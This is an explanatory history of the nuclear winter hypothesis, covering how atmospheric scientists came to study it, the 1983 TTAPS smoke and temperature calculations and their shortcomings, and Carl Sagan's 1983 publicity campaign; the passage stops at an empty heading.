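# Nuclear winter and the entry of atmospheric scientists into nuclear strategy

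## How did atmospheric scientists come to study nuclear war?

Nuclear winter is a severe cooling of the Earth's surface, lasting months or years, that smoke from burning cities could cause after a nuclear war. The idea reached a wide public in late 1983. That December, the journal *Science* published *Nuclear Winter* by Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan, five American scientists who studied the atmospheres of the Earth and other planets. The group and the paper both became known as TTAPS, after the scientists' initials. Strategists, weapons physicists and other climate scientists disputed the result for the rest of the decade. Research nearly stopped after the Cold War and picked up again in 2007. *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* (Scouras, Ice and Proper, 2024), a review for the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, still describes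 the science as unsettled.

The dispute was about whose expertise to trust as well as about the effects of smoke. By 1983, recognised experts on nuclear war had spent nearly forty years working out what the weapons would do. Scientists who studied Martian dust and volcanic haze were now telling them that they had missed what might be the largest effect. Nobody can test such a catastrophe, and whether to believe the newcomers depends partly on how they came to study nuclear war and on the knowledge and methods they brought from their own fields.

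In the theory of nuclear winter, the intense light and heat of a nuclear explosion start fires a long way from the burst. In a city, those fires burn buildings, their contents and stores of fuel, producing smoke that contains soot (black carbon), which absorbs sunlight strongly. Hot air over the fires carries the soot upward. Sunlight then heats the soot and the air around it, so both keep rising, a process known as self-lofting. Soot that reaches the stratosphere, the layer of air above the weather, can stay there for years because it never rains there, as Toon told the Future of Life Institute in *Brian Toon on Nuclear Winter, Asteroids, Volcanoes, and the Future of Humanity* (2022). Winds spread it around the globe. The soot blocks much of the incoming sunlight but lets most of the infrared heat from the ground escape to space. Levi and Rothman call this an inverse greenhouse effect in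 *Nuclear winter*, a 1985 review in *Physics Today*. The ground cools, and crops fail, including in countries that took no part in the war.

### The experts on nuclear war and what they counted

Nuclear strategy in the Cold War rested on deterrence. Each side tried to prevent an attack by making sure that the attacker would suffer unbearable retaliation. A first strike, meant to destroy the enemy's nuclear forces before the enemy could use them, threatened this arrangement. Strategists also distinguished counterforce attacks, on military forces such as missile silos and bomber bases, from countervalue attacks, on cities and industry. The choice of target turned out to matter for the climate. Sagan (1983) explained in *Nuclear Winter*, an article for the Sunday supplement *Parade*, that explosions at ground level against hardened silos throw up fine dust, while explosions in the air over cities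 and softer military sites start fires that produce smoke. Counterforce and countervalue attacks overlap in practice because many military targets are in or near cities.

Before 1982, three groups of people spoke with authority on nuclear war. Civilian strategists worked at institutes such as the RAND Corporation and the Hudson Institute. Military planners chose the targets and kept the plans secret. Physicists at the Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratories designed the bombs and knew the most about the first seconds and minutes after an explosion.

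According to the National Academies' *Evolution of Knowledge About Long-Term Nuclear Effects*, an appendix to a 1985 report, strategists argued into the early 1960s over whether blast or fire should count as the main means of destruction. They settled on blast because every explosion was certain to produce it, and they treated fire as secondary. This made sense for planners who had to guarantee the destruction of a particular target, since a fire might spread or go out depending on the weather. But it also meant that people doing the standard calculations had little need to estimate how much of a city would burn, let alone where the smoke would go.

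Fallout, the radioactive debris that drifts down after an explosion, joined the list of familiar effects largely through an accident. In March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Bravo, on Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. It exploded with the force of 15 million tons of TNT (15 megatons), about double what its designers expected. According to Atomic Archive's *Worldwide Effects of Nuclear War*, a fine ash began to settle roughly six hours later on a Japanese fishing boat some 90 miles downwind and on the inhabited atoll of Rongelap, where many children later developed thyroid disease. The US government had been studying fallout since 1949, so specialists knew of the hazard, but its reach was a surprise. By the early 1980s the familiar effects were blast, fire, fallout and possibly damage to the ozone layer, as *Physics Today* listed them in *Atmospheric calculations suggest a nuclear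 winter*.

Researchers had considered how nuclear weapons might affect the climate as early as the 1950s. In an unpublicised 1956 study, the US Weather Bureau considered it conceivable that bombs could throw enough dust into the stratosphere to start a new ice age, according to *Wintry Doom* (2022), Spencer Weart's history for the American Institute of Physics. In 1965 Robert Ayres at the Hudson Institute examined blast, fire and fallout together and thought very severe environmental effects possible, but according to the National Academies he could not assemble the data to make a convincing case. Edward Batten at RAND examined the climatic effect of dust in 1966, and Livermore also studied dust in the 1960s.

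In 1950, smoke from a forest fire in western Canada crossed the continent and, by one estimate, kept the temperature in Washington several degrees Celsius below the forecast maximum. Harry Wexler of the US Weather Bureau wrote the article that Levi and Rothman cite for this. Toon recalled in another interview with the Future of Life Institute that Wexler also took part in the 1950s inquiries into the environmental effects of nuclear weapons. Wexler therefore knew about both the cooling effect of smoke and the environmental effects of nuclear weapons some thirty years before scientists studied nuclear winter. A few reports in the 1960s mentioned smoke from nuclear fires in passing, but nobody quantified it.

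Martin (1988), in *Nuclear winter*, a sociological study of the controversy, suggests that the military focused on immediate effects because those decide battles and provide an obvious deterrent, and that military scientists have less freedom to publish. This is plausible, though Martin offers it only as arguable. The lack of data probably mattered as much. In 1965 nobody had good measurements of how soot absorbs light, or spacecraft data on how a planet-wide cloud of particles changes the temperature below it.

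### Ozone, Mars, volcanoes and an asteroid

Atmospheric scientists came to study nuclear war through their work on ozone. In the early 1970s the United States was debating supersonic airliners, whose exhaust contains nitrogen oxides that destroy ozone in the stratosphere. Nuclear fireballs also make nitrogen oxides, by burning nitrogen in the air, and Martin notes the irony that researchers first looked at past bomb tests to show that the airliners would do little harm. Several of them then considered what nuclear war would do to the ozone layer. In 1973 Foley and Ruderman pointed out that megaton-sized explosions would carry the oxides up into the ozone layer, and in 1974 Hampson suggested that a full-scale war could remove nearly all the ozone and expose the ground to strong ultraviolet light for a year or more.

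The National Research Council of the US National Academies studied the question in 1975. It concluded that a large war could destroy about half of the world's ozone, but that the dust from 10,000 megatons of high-yield explosions at ground level would probably cool the Earth only slightly, no more than the 1883 eruption of Krakatau had. The council warned that little was known about climate and that it could not rule out more dramatic changes. A few critics, including the ecologist Paul Ehrlich, objected that the panel had dismissed possible calamities, and some pointed to the vast fires that a war would light. Their objection was good, but they had no calculations to support it.

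The calculation grew indirectly out of research on Mars. When the American spacecraft Mariner 9 went into orbit there in late 1971, a dust storm covered the entire planet. According to Sagan, its instruments showed over the following months that dust high in the atmosphere absorbed sunlight and warmed the air around it, while the surface below, in partial darkness, became much colder than usual. As the dust settled, the upper air cooled and the surface warmed again. The scientists could calculate from the amount of dust how cold the surface should have been and compare the result with temperature readings.

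Sagan then worked with Pollack and Toon, both at NASA's Ames Research Center in California, to apply the same physics to volcanic eruptions on Earth. Eruptions put fine particles (aerosols) into the high atmosphere, and the cooling the group calculated, generally a fraction of a degree, agreed well with measurements. This agreement is the best reason for taking the later work seriously, but the model could still be wrong about fires across a continent, because eruptions are small disturbances and their particles differ from soot. Even Tambora, the Indonesian eruption of 1815 that brought June snow to New England the next year, may have lowered the average temperature of the Northern Hemisphere by less than one degree. Mineral dust mostly scatters sunlight, and much of the scattered light still reaches the ground, whereas soot absorbs it.

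In 1980 the physicist Luis Alvarez, his son Walter, a geologist, and two colleagues reported unusual amounts of iridium, a metal rare in the Earth's crust, in a thin layer of clay laid down when the dinosaurs died out. They proposed that an asteroid had struck the Earth and raised a worldwide cloud of dust, which blocked sunlight, stopped plants from growing and starved the animals that depended on them. Such an impact would release about ten thousand times the energy of a 5,000-megaton war, so scientists could not apply the result directly to nuclear war. Still, the proposal made atmospheric scientists consider that sudden darkness could happen, and it gave those with aerosol models a new problem to study.

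Two groups made the connection to nuclear war at about the same time. Toon remembers that after he gave a talk on the asteroid, someone in the audience asked about nuclear weapons, which also put a lot of material into the air. He telephoned Turco, a friend who worked on the effects of nuclear weapons at R&D Associates, a company near Los Angeles. The two had considered the subject before and found little of interest, but this time they kept working on it, and the dust began to look important. William Moran raised the same parallel inside the National Research Council in March 1981. A Council panel met in December 1981 and again in April 1982 to look at dust from nuclear explosions, which was still everyone's focus.

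### Crutzen and Birks find the smoke

Research on the smoke from nuclear war began when *Ambio*, an environmental journal of the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, was preparing a special issue on the consequences of nuclear war, and its editors asked Paul Crutzen to write about the atmosphere. He was an obvious choice. *A Tribute to Paul Crutzen (1933–2021)* (Fishman, Birks and colleagues, 2023) records that Crutzen, a Dutch scientist with a doctorate in meteorology from Stockholm, had done the early work on nitrogen oxides and ozone that helped set off the dispute over supersonic aircraft, and that he later won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry. He had also just been in Brazil, collecting smoke from burning forest to find out how much carbon dioxide the fires released.

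Crutzen and John Birks, a chemist at the University of Colorado, set out to calculate the loss of ozone, as they had been commissioned to do. *Ambio* had given all its contributors the same imaginary war, in which 14,741 warheads totaling 5,742 megatons exploded in June 1985. Their model showed no significant reduction in the ozone layer. This was because the arsenals had changed since the 1950s. Both superpowers were replacing their largest bombs with more numerous smaller ones, whose fireballs do not climb as far into the stratosphere and so deliver less nitrogen oxide there. The writer Jonathan Schell had just published a widely read series in *The New Yorker* arguing that nuclear war could end human life, chiefly through the loss of ozone. Martin observes that the basis for this claim had largely gone by then. While working on the ozone question, Crutzen and Birks happened to think about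 the fires that a nuclear war would start.

In *The Atmosphere after a Nuclear War: Twilight at Noon*, Crutzen and Birks (1982) estimated how much smoke would rise if the war burned one million square kilometres of forest. They added that burning cities, and especially petroleum stores, might produce even more. They concluded that the smoke would cut the sunlight reaching the ground at noon by at least a factor of two, and possibly by more than one hundred.

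A rough calculation shows how fairly ordinary quantities of smoke can produce a range that wide. Optical depth, written $\tau$, measures how strongly a layer dims a beam of light, and the fraction of the beam that gets through is $e^{-\tau}$. An optical depth of 0.69 halves the light, 1 lets through about 37 percent, and 4.6 lets through 1 percent. For a layer that only absorbs, the optical depth is the mass of smoke above each square metre of ground multiplied by the area of light that each gram blocks, which the TTAPS group later took to be about 2 square metres per gram. So a third of a gram of smoke over each square metre halves the sunlight, and 2.3 grams leave one percent of it. Spread over half of the Northern Hemisphere, these amounts come to roughly 45 million tonnes and a little under 300 million tonnes. (Studies of nuclear winter measure soot and smoke in teragrams, and one teragram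 is one million tonnes.) About six and a half times as much smoke turns a dull day into near darkness. The calculation leaves out scattering and assumes that the sun is directly overhead, but it explains why the dispute centred on the amount of smoke.

Crutzen and Birks did not calculate a change in temperature, though later accounts are not always clear about this. The American Institute of Physics history has Crutzen concluding that war could bring "a frozen twilight". But Scouras and colleagues state that the paper did not address the reduction of temperature, and the National Academies credit it only with suggesting changes in weather and short-term climate. The narrower reading fits how others reacted, since the TTAPS group went on to calculate the missing temperature change.

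By later estimates, the figure of a million square kilometres of burned forest was several times too high. A study reported by Levi and Rothman put the area at no more than 70,000 square kilometres after a 4,100-megaton attack on targets outside cities, and the National Academies assumed 250,000 for a somewhat larger attack. The general point that smoke could matter more than dust survived, as did the almost incidental remark about cities and oil.

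Crutzen and Birks circulated a draft of their paper early in 1982, before it came out in June. At the April meeting of the National Research Council's panel, Turco presented first results on dust from his work with Toon, Pollack and Ackerman, and he and another scientist, Eric Jones, told the panel about the smoke. Its members saw at once that the findings were important. Moran wrote to the Council's chairman that there were now enough data to justify a thorough study, and talks with the Department of Defense followed. According to Reason's *Nuclear Winter* (1985), Turco realised when he read the draft that ground deprived of that much sunlight could become very cold. Turco also coined the phrase "nuclear winter".

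### The TTAPS group and its review

Turco knew about nuclear weapons and had built a computer model of a haze-filled atmosphere. His employer had studied the fires that nuclear weapons start, which made him the closest the group had to an insider. Toon and Pollack had worked on Mars and volcanoes. Ackerman, also at Ames, collaborated with Toon and had worked on the dust calculations from the start.

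Sagan's contribution is harder to establish. He was an astronomer at Cornell University, had taught both Pollack and Toon, and was by far the best-known scientist in America after his television series *Cosmos*. David Grinspoon, a planetary scientist who knew all five, says Sagan was not a major scientific contributor to the paper, according to Smithsonian magazine's *When Carl Sagan Warned the World About Nuclear Winter*, which describes his role as largely clearing obstacles. Grinspoon's account is compatible with Sagan having contributed to the earlier research on Mars, from which the whole approach descended. Sagan was also less naive about weapons than his later critics assumed, having started his career on a classified nuclear-weapons project, according to Lethal Heating's *The Atomic Origins of Climate Science* (2017).

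NASA was one of the obstacles. Three of the five authors worked at Ames, and the agency's managers did not like the subject. The historian Lawrence Badash, in a 2009 note on his book *A Nuclear Winter's Tale*, explains that they let the scientists investigate nuclear winter but cautioned them not to talk about nuclear war. War lay outside the business of a civilian space agency. The Reagan administration was also building up the nuclear arsenal, and a finding that seemed to undermine that policy might cost NASA money. Sagan's gift for publicity particularly worried the managers. His biographer Keay Davidson describes the director of Ames, Clarence Syvertson, as terrified of antagonising the administration. Pollack telephoned Sagan, whose fame gave him influence, and Syvertson dropped his objections after Sagan intervened.

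In spring 1983 the group presented its draft to other scientists at a closed meeting, months before *Science* published the paper. Sagan wrote that autumn that more than 100 scientists in the United States, Europe and the Soviet Union had scrutinised the results, and that only points of detail remained in dispute. He was describing the review of his own paper, and because the discussion was private, outsiders could not judge how serious the remaining disputes were.

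At least one correction to the draft was large. Michael MacCracken, a climate modeller at Livermore, later told Martin that the draft had taken a war of 10,000 megatons as its standard case. By his account, after comments from other scientists, the authors corrected an error of a factor of two in the density of the smoke and also cut the standard war to 5,000 megatons. The two changes cancelled out, leaving the predicted consequences the same, so the correction must have increased the estimated effect of the smoke from each megaton. There was a respectable reason to move to 5,000 megatons, since it was close to the figure that *Ambio* had already used and Sagan says that many other studies had the same baseline, though a suspicious reader will say that the authors made the change to keep their result. The reviewers also caught an error that would otherwise have gone into print.

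The group's main tool was a model first developed to study volcanic eruptions. It tracked sunlight, heat and particles up and down a single column of air that represented the whole atmosphere, and its developers had checked the physics against real eruptions and against Mars. It was fair to ask whether such a model could handle a disturbance as violent as nuclear war, and Badash notes that many scientists at the time did not yet accept computer modelling as a way of establishing facts.

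The gaps were in the scientists' knowledge of the war and the fires. They had no access to the targeting plans, and Martin complains that they gave no detailed strategic rationale for any of their scenarios. Targeting directly affects the amount of smoke, because many warheads may fall on the same city, which can burn only once. Levi and Rothman mention an estimate that 60 might fall on Moscow alone. In their lower estimate, they assume that overlap between warheads cuts the burned urban area to a quarter.

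Researchers knew little about the cities themselves. They estimated fuel loading, the mass of burnable material per unit area, from a few surveys of the contents of typical American buildings and guesses about building heights and density. They had less data for Soviet cities. Estimates of the smoke produced per tonne of fuel came from small laboratory fires and deliberate burns of forest debris. Researchers had hardly any evidence of how much soot would immediately fall back in the black rain that can form over a large fire, as it did at Hiroshima. In 1985, Levi and Rothman combined the plausible ranges for all these quantities and got a total of between 4 and 318 million tonnes of smoke. The column model could not narrow that range because the amount of smoke was one of its inputs.

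## What did the 1983 study calculate?

The cooling would depend on how much smoke and dust a war produced, so the TTAPS group worked through several dozen hypothetical wars, from a 100-megaton attack on cities to exchanges of 10,000 megatons. For each one, the group estimated the smoke and dust, calculated how much these would dim the sunlight, and used its column model to find how cold the land would get.

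### The imaginary war

The baseline case was a war of 5,000 megatons. In *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe*, a *Foreign Affairs* article, Sagan (1983) explained why the group concentrated on wars of about this size. The United States and the Soviet Union had around 18,000 strategic warheads, meant for use against each other's homelands, with a combined yield of about 10,000 megatons. Some would fail, and the enemy would destroy others before they could be used. But most military planners doubted that anyone could keep a small nuclear war small, so Sagan thought a serious study had to look mainly at wars of 5,000 to 7,000 megatons.

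In the baseline scenario, as Levi and Rothman describe it, just over half of the yield exploded at ground level, presumably against missile silos. These explosions threw up 960 million tonnes of dust, but only a fraction was both fine enough and high enough to stay up for long. Roughly another fifth of the yield exploded in the air over softer military targets such as air bases. The remaining 1,000 megatons, a fifth of the total, exploded over cities and industry and produced about 60 percent of the smoke, so total yield is a poor guide to a war's effect on the climate.

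Sagan also addressed the objection that nobody had detected a cooling after the superpowers exploded hundreds of megatons in the atmosphere, before a treaty ended such tests in 1963. He pointed out that the tests were spread over many years and took place over scrub desert, coral atolls and tundra, where they set no fires.

### From fires to smoke

The group calculated the amount of smoke by multiplying the area that burns by the fuel burned per square metre, the share of that fuel that becomes fine smoke, and the share of the smoke that remains after any black rain. Levi and Rothman set out the baseline values for each kind of land.

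| | Forest | Outer city | City centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area burned (km²) | 500,000 | 228,000 | 12,000 |
| Fuel burned per square metre | 5 kg | 15 kg | 100 kg |
| Share that becomes fine smoke | 3.2% | 4.5% | 2.3% |
| Share left after black rain | 100% | 75% | 50% |
| Smoke (Tg) | 81 | 115 | 14 |

In the outer city, for example, burning 15 kilograms of fuel per square metre over 228,000 square kilometres consumes 3.4 billion tonnes of fuel. About 4.5 percent of this, or 154 million tonnes, becomes fine smoke. Rain removes a quarter, leaving 115 million tonnes, or 115 Tg. The three kinds of land together give 210 Tg, and long-smouldering fires bring the total to about 225 Tg. Only part of this smoke is soot. Studies since 2007 usually count only soot, so their masses are not directly comparable with the TTAPS figure.

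City centres contribute only 14 Tg of smoke, even though they contain so much fuel. The group assumed that the inner 5 percent of the city area would burn completely in firestorms, which are mass fires with one central column of rising air that draws wind inward from all sides. The contribution is small because they also assumed that a firestorm makes only half as much smoke per tonne of fuel as an ordinary city fire, and that rain then removes half of that smoke.

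Both of the large areas in the table look high. The forest area is half of what Crutzen and Birks had used, but it is still the only baseline value outside the range that Levi and Rothman considered plausible. If the forest area were 70,000 square kilometres, the limit in the study they cite, forest smoke would fall to 11 Tg and the total, excluding smouldering fires, would fall to about 140 Tg.

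The urban area matters more. To burn 240,000 square kilometres of city, the attackers would have to spread their 1,000 megatons evenly over virtually every city in the developed countries with more than 100,000 people. Levi and Rothman accepted this as an upper limit but called it very improbable, since it would probably take a deliberate policy by both alliances to burn nearly all of each other's cities. The group's values for fuel and emissions were reasonable for the time, but the word "baseline" is slightly misleading, because a reader who takes it to mean the most likely war will overestimate how much of the world's urban area is likely to burn.

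The height of the smoke determines how long it lasts. In Sagan's summary, smoke from forest fires starts low in the troposphere, the layer of air that contains the weather. Smoke from city fires reaches at least the upper troposphere, and firestorms may carry some soot into the lower stratosphere. Most of the smoke therefore starts where rain normally removes it within a few weeks. The fireballs carry a significant fraction of the dust into the stratosphere, where it could stay for more than a year. Researchers still disagree about how much soot fires could lift that high.

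### From smoke to darkness

A short formula connects the mass of smoke to its optical depth. If $k$ is the area of light that each gram blocks, $M$ the mass of smoke and $A$ the area it covers, then

$$\tau = \frac{kM}{A}$$

and the share of the direct beam that passes is $e^{-\tau}$, as before. In the baseline, 225 Tg (2.25 × 10¹⁴ grams) covers the Northern Hemisphere, which has an area of 2.55 × 10¹⁴ square metres. That is 0.88 grams over each square metre. With the group's value of 2 square metres per gram for absorption, the optical depth is 1.76, and $e^{-1.76}$ is 0.17. About 17 percent of the light gets through.

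The TTAPS paper, however, states in its abstract that average light levels could fall to a few percent of normal. Much of the difference comes from the angle of the sun, because the 17 percent figure assumes the sun is directly overhead. When the sun is 30 degrees above the horizon, its light crosses twice as much smoke, which doubles the effective optical depth to about 3.5 and lets only 3 percent through.

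Optical depth can measure absorption alone or extinction, which counts both the light that smoke absorbs and the light it scatters out of the beam. For the 100-megaton attack on cities, the abstract gives an average optical depth greater than 2 for weeks, although this attack makes only about 60 percent as much smoke as the baseline. Absorption alone would give about 1.1, so the abstract's figure must include scattering, which implies that each gram of smoke blocks light over an area of nearly 4 square metres or more. Some of the scattered light still reaches the ground, so absorption is a better guide to how much energy the surface loses.

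The same formula works for the soot amounts in newer studies. Climate modellers have often used 5 Tg for a war between India and Pakistan and 150 Tg for one between the United States and Russia. Spread evenly over the globe (5.1 × 10¹⁴ square metres), these come to about 0.01 and 0.3 grams per square metre. Pure soot blocks more light per gram than mixed smoke, so the table below also shows the result for a round 10 square metres per gram.

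| | Grams per square metre | Direct beam passing at $k$ = 2 | Direct beam passing at $k$ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 Tg of soot, whole globe | 0.01 | 98% | 91% |
| 150 Tg of soot, whole globe | 0.3 | 56% | 5% |
| 225 Tg of smoke, Northern Hemisphere | 0.88 | 17% | Not applicable |

With 5 Tg of soot, the sky would look nearly normal for either value of $k$. With 150 Tg, one value would give a dull day and the other near darkness, so the soot's optical properties matter as well as its mass.

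The early estimates of smoke left a wide range of possible dimming. Levi and Rothman report that the National Academies put its own baseline at 180 Tg, with possible values from 20 to 650 Tg. For smoke spread over the Northern Hemisphere, at 2 square metres per gram, the formula gives about 85 percent of an overhead beam getting through 20 Tg and less than 1 percent getting through 650 Tg.

A war of 10,000 megatons would not necessarily be twice as bad as the baseline. The baseline war already burns nearly every large city in the developed world, so the extra explosions would burn few new ones. Even if the smoke doubled, the share of an overhead beam of light it absorbs would rise only from 83 percent to 97 percent. The extra smoke would mainly prolong the darkness. For example, if rain and settling remove half of the smoke every two weeks, twice as much smoke takes two weeks longer to thin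 to any given level.

### From darkness to cold

The group then put the smoke and dust into its radiative-convective model, which represents a single column of air. The radiative part divides the column into layers and calculates how much sunlight each layer absorbs or scatters and how much infrared heat it absorbs and emits. Normally the ground absorbs sunlight and warms the air just above it, which rises and carries heat upward. The convective part represents this by mixing heat upward whenever the lower air becomes too warm compared with the air above. The model's only dimension is height, so it leaves out wind blowing into the column from outside.

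Smoke reverses the usual arrangement by letting sunlight heat the smoky layers several kilometres up while the ground cools. Warm air then lies on top of cold air, which stops convection, so little of the heat above reaches the surface. This inverse greenhouse effect depends on the smoke being fine, and most of the particles are less than a thousandth of a millimetre in radius.

A rough check on the size of the result is to compare it with the natural greenhouse effect, which keeps the Earth's surface about 33°C warmer than it would otherwise be. Smoke that absorbs sunlight above most of the greenhouse gases removes much of this warming, so a fall of around 30°C is plausible. The comparison is loose because dark smoke also changes how much sunlight the planet reflects.

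In the baseline case, the temperature over land fell by about 30°C in the first 20 days and was still below normal a year later. Levi and Rothman give about 35°C as the largest drop in the first calculations. If the starting temperature is taken as the world average of about 14°C, these drops put the lowest point at roughly −16 to −21°C, some three weeks after the war. This agrees with the paper's abstract, according to which land temperatures could reach −15 to −25°C after many of the wars of several thousand megatons. Accounts that put the baseline low near −20°C about a month after the war are about right on the temperature but slightly late on the date.

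The group also separated the effects of smoke and dust. Smoke caused the severe cold, and dust prolonged it. In a war fought entirely with explosions in the air, which raise no dust, the cold ended sooner. With dust and no smoke, the temperature fell by at most 7°C but was still several degrees below normal after 300 days.

The dust result is easier to trust than the smoke result. The calculated cooling from dust averaged about 3°C over land in the first year. Levi and Rothman considered this consistent with a drop of 1°C for the whole hemisphere, oceans included, about what they would expect by analogy with the Tambora eruption. No past event offers a similar check on the calculated effect of 225 Tg of smoke.

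The study also calculated that people in northern mid-latitudes, far from any target, could receive up to 50 rads of radiation from fallout outside the body over days to weeks, and probably as much again or more from radioactive material inside it. (The rad is an older unit of absorbed radiation, and several hundred received at once are often fatal.) It predicted that damage to the ozone layer would let more ultraviolet light reach the ground once the smoke had cleared.

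### What one column of air leaves out

The most important omission was the ocean. Water stores so much heat that the sea surface cools slowly, and air from the sea keeps the land warmer. The temperatures above are for land on a planet without oceans, so they exaggerate the cooling. To account for this, the researchers also ran the model with an ocean surface, and from the two results they estimated that the drop would be about 30 percent smaller in the middle of continents and 70 percent smaller near coasts. A fall of 30°C would then become 21°C inland and 9°C on the coast. Averaged over the year, temperatures would be about −7°C inland and 5°C on the coast, which would still be disastrous for farming but is much milder than the temperatures in the abstract, which doesn't mention the correction.

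Turco, Toon and colleagues later described their results differently. *Climate and Smoke*, their 1990 review, says that the 1983 study projected average land coolings of 10 to 25°C, with a maximum of 30 to 35°C in continental interiors. Levi and Rothman treat drops of that larger size as the result before any allowance for the ocean. On either reading, 30°C is too high for the average cooling of the world's land. The review also describes the 1983 results as first-order estimates, intended to get the general size of the effect right and little more.

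The column model left out wind, which brings mild sea air over the continents, so it made the land too cold. It could not simulate wind carrying smoke across the equator, which thins the smoke in the north and extends the cooling to the Southern Hemisphere, but the authors warned in the abstract that heated smoke and dust might greatly speed up the movement of particles southward. The model also missed self-lofting driven by the circulation of the atmosphere, which could keep smoke above the rain for much longer and prolong the cooling beyond what the group calculated.

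The calculations used sunlight averaged over the year. This understates the cooling from a war in summer, when strong sunlight normally warms the land and crops are growing, and overstates it for a war in winter. The abstract nevertheless stated that a 100-megaton attack on cities could bring freezing temperatures "even in summer", which a calculation with average sunlight can't support by itself.

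The model also spread the smoke over the hemisphere instantly and evenly. Real smoke would begin as separate plumes and, by the paper's estimate, take one to two weeks to encircle the Earth. Patchy smoke lets more light through overall. If the baseline smoke covered only half of the hemisphere at twice the thickness, about 3 percent of an overhead beam would get through the smoke and all of it would reach the ground elsewhere. The average would be 51 percent, compared with 17 percent for evenly spread smoke. The average cooling would therefore be smaller, but places under the thick plumes would be darker than in the model.

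The smoke may have stayed in the air longer than the group estimated, because none of the early models included the smoke's effect on rainfall. Warm air over cold air tends to suppress the rising currents that produce rain, and with less rain the smoke would last longer. Levi and Rothman noted that a nuclear winter could greatly alter the weather that normally clears smoke away.

The combined effect of these errors is hard to estimate. Leaving out the oceans and spreading the smoke evenly made the cooling too severe, while leaving out changes in rainfall and the lofting of smoke probably made it too short. The abstract calls the results "necessarily imprecise" because of the range of possible wars and uncertain physical values, but it does not mention that the model had only one dimension. Covey, Schneider and Thompson's *Global atmospheric effects of massive smoke injections from a nuclear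 war* (1984), an early three-dimensional study, still showed temperatures in continental interiors dropping well below freezing within days.

### The 100-megaton attack

The smallest case, a 100-megaton attack, was the most important one for strategists. Everyone already expected a war of 5,000 megatons to be ruinous, and Sagan cites estimates of several hundred million to 1.1 billion immediate deaths in a major war that included attacks on cities. A severe winter would make such a war worse but would hardly change anyone's reasons for avoiding it. The 100-megaton attack used only 0.8 percent of the yield in the world's strategic arsenals, by Sagan's count, but according to the abstract it could still bring months of freezing temperatures on land. If that was right, a nuclear power would have to cut its arsenal very deeply before it lost the ability to cause a nuclear winter. Sagan developed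 this argument into his idea of a threshold.

The 100-megaton attack had a small total yield but hit a large number of cities. To make so much smoke, every bomb had to explode over the built-up centre of a city, where the fuel is densest. Levi and Rothman estimated that the fires covered about a tenth of the urban area of some 1,000 cities, nearly every city of more than 100,000 people in the developed countries. More than 500 million people lived in these cities. A limited war that spared cities could use a much higher yield and still produce far less smoke.

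The result also depended on changed assumptions. For this case the group doubled the fuel loading in city centres and doubled the share of the urban area that counted as centre. It also more than doubled the net smoke from each tonne of fuel, mainly by assuming that the fires burned less completely and that rain removed less of the smoke. Each change might be defensible, but together they increased the smoke nearly tenfold. With the baseline values, the same attack would have produced about 14 Tg of smoke, the amount that the baseline gives for city centres. Spread over the Northern Hemisphere, 14 Tg has an absorption optical depth of 0.11 and lets through about 90 percent of sunlight from directly overhead. With the changed values, the attack produced about 135 Tg, which lets through about 35 percent.

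In the group's defence, no measurements ruled out the higher values, and the baseline had assumed rather little smoke from firestorms. But the group wrote in the abstract that the yield threshold for major effects "may be very low" without mentioning that it had changed its assumptions to get this result. A reader who compared the two wars in the abstract would conclude that 100 megatons could do nearly as much damage to the climate as 5,000, when much of the similarity came from assuming that city centres burned differently in the smaller war.

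## How did Sagan take the finding to the public?

Sagan described the group's results to readers of *Parade*, a Sunday newspaper supplement, on 30 October 1983. *Science* published the calculations on 23 December. Between those dates, there was a conference attended by television crews, a satellite conversation with scientists in Moscow, and a television debate that tens of millions of Americans watched. Some critics objected to this order as strongly as they objected to the science.

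### From Cambridge to Washington

Preparations began in the spring. Scientists reviewed the group's draft at a closed meeting in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from 22 to 26 April. Sagan wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that almost 100 attended. In the same month, according to Reason, a libertarian magazine that attacked the campaign in 1985, the organisers of the Washington conference hired a public-relations agency, Porter & Novelli Associates. That committed them to a publicity campaign before anyone could know how the paper would fare at *Science*. The agency's chairman, Jack Porter, told a publication for science writers that the campaign cost $100,000.

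In *Nuclear Autumn, Nuclear Winter*, a master's thesis that draws on the historian William Knoblauch's work, Powell (2023) says Sagan himself enlisted the firm. Powell also credits Sagan with organising the conference, so the two accounts may describe the same decision. The firm promoted the conference, recruited artists to depict a nuclear winter and helped set up the link with Moscow.

The cover of *Parade* showed the Earth half in grey shadow and dotted with snow, beside the question "Would nuclear war be the end of the world?" Smithsonian magazine says more than 10 million Americans received the issue, while Martin gives a circulation of 30 million and Powell counts 80 million readers. Inside, a box headed "Something you can do" asked readers to write to President Reagan and the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, and *Parade* promised to deliver the letters. Powell remarks on the mismatch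 between the worst catastrophe in human history and the proposed remedy of writing two letters.

The Conference on the Long-Term Worldwide Biological Consequences of Nuclear War opened the next day, Halloween, at the Sheraton Washington Hotel. The organisers wanted to reach teachers, business executives and public officials as well as scientists. Sagan told the audience that he wished his subject were "only a ghost story", as Fellman recounts in *'Nuclear Winter' Comes In From The Cold*. About 600 people attended, according to Time's *Two new portraits of doomsday add fuel to the arms debate*. In his column *'The Dark Nuclear Winter'*, the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader, who attended, describes a nearly full room with a great many cameras. Sagan and the Stanford biologist Paul Ehrlich gave summaries on the first day, and panels discussed the detailed analyses on the second. Nader noticed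 that many in the audience "got the message on day one" and did not come back.

The people who left early missed the part of the programme most likely to raise doubts. An important test was also still in progress. The *Aftermath of nuclear war tip sheet*, which the National Center for Atmospheric Research in Colorado prepared for reporters, mentioned that Curt Covey was using the centre's global climate model to estimate how a nuclear war might affect the climate. Covey and his colleagues published their first results the following March.

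Four Soviet scientists joined by satellite, including Evgeni Velikhov, a vice president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences. According to Time, they said they had independently reached roughly the same conclusions. They had done their own calculations, but not in isolation from the Americans, since the Soviet climate modeller Vladimir Aleksandrov had attended the review in Cambridge six months earlier.

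The timing looked bad at first, because a bomb had just killed American marines in Beirut and American troops had invaded the Caribbean island of Grenada. Porter thought the invasion eventually helped, because restrictions on covering it left reporters short of news and they "had to come back and write about something else". Three weeks later, on 20 November, about 100 million people watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on the United States. Sagan took part in the discussion that the ABC network broadcast afterwards. Knoblauch (2014), in a review of work by the historian Paul Rubinson, estimates that Sagan's warning reached tens of millions of Americans through this appearance alone. Sagan also prepared presentations for a tour of college campuses.

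### "Cannot be excluded"

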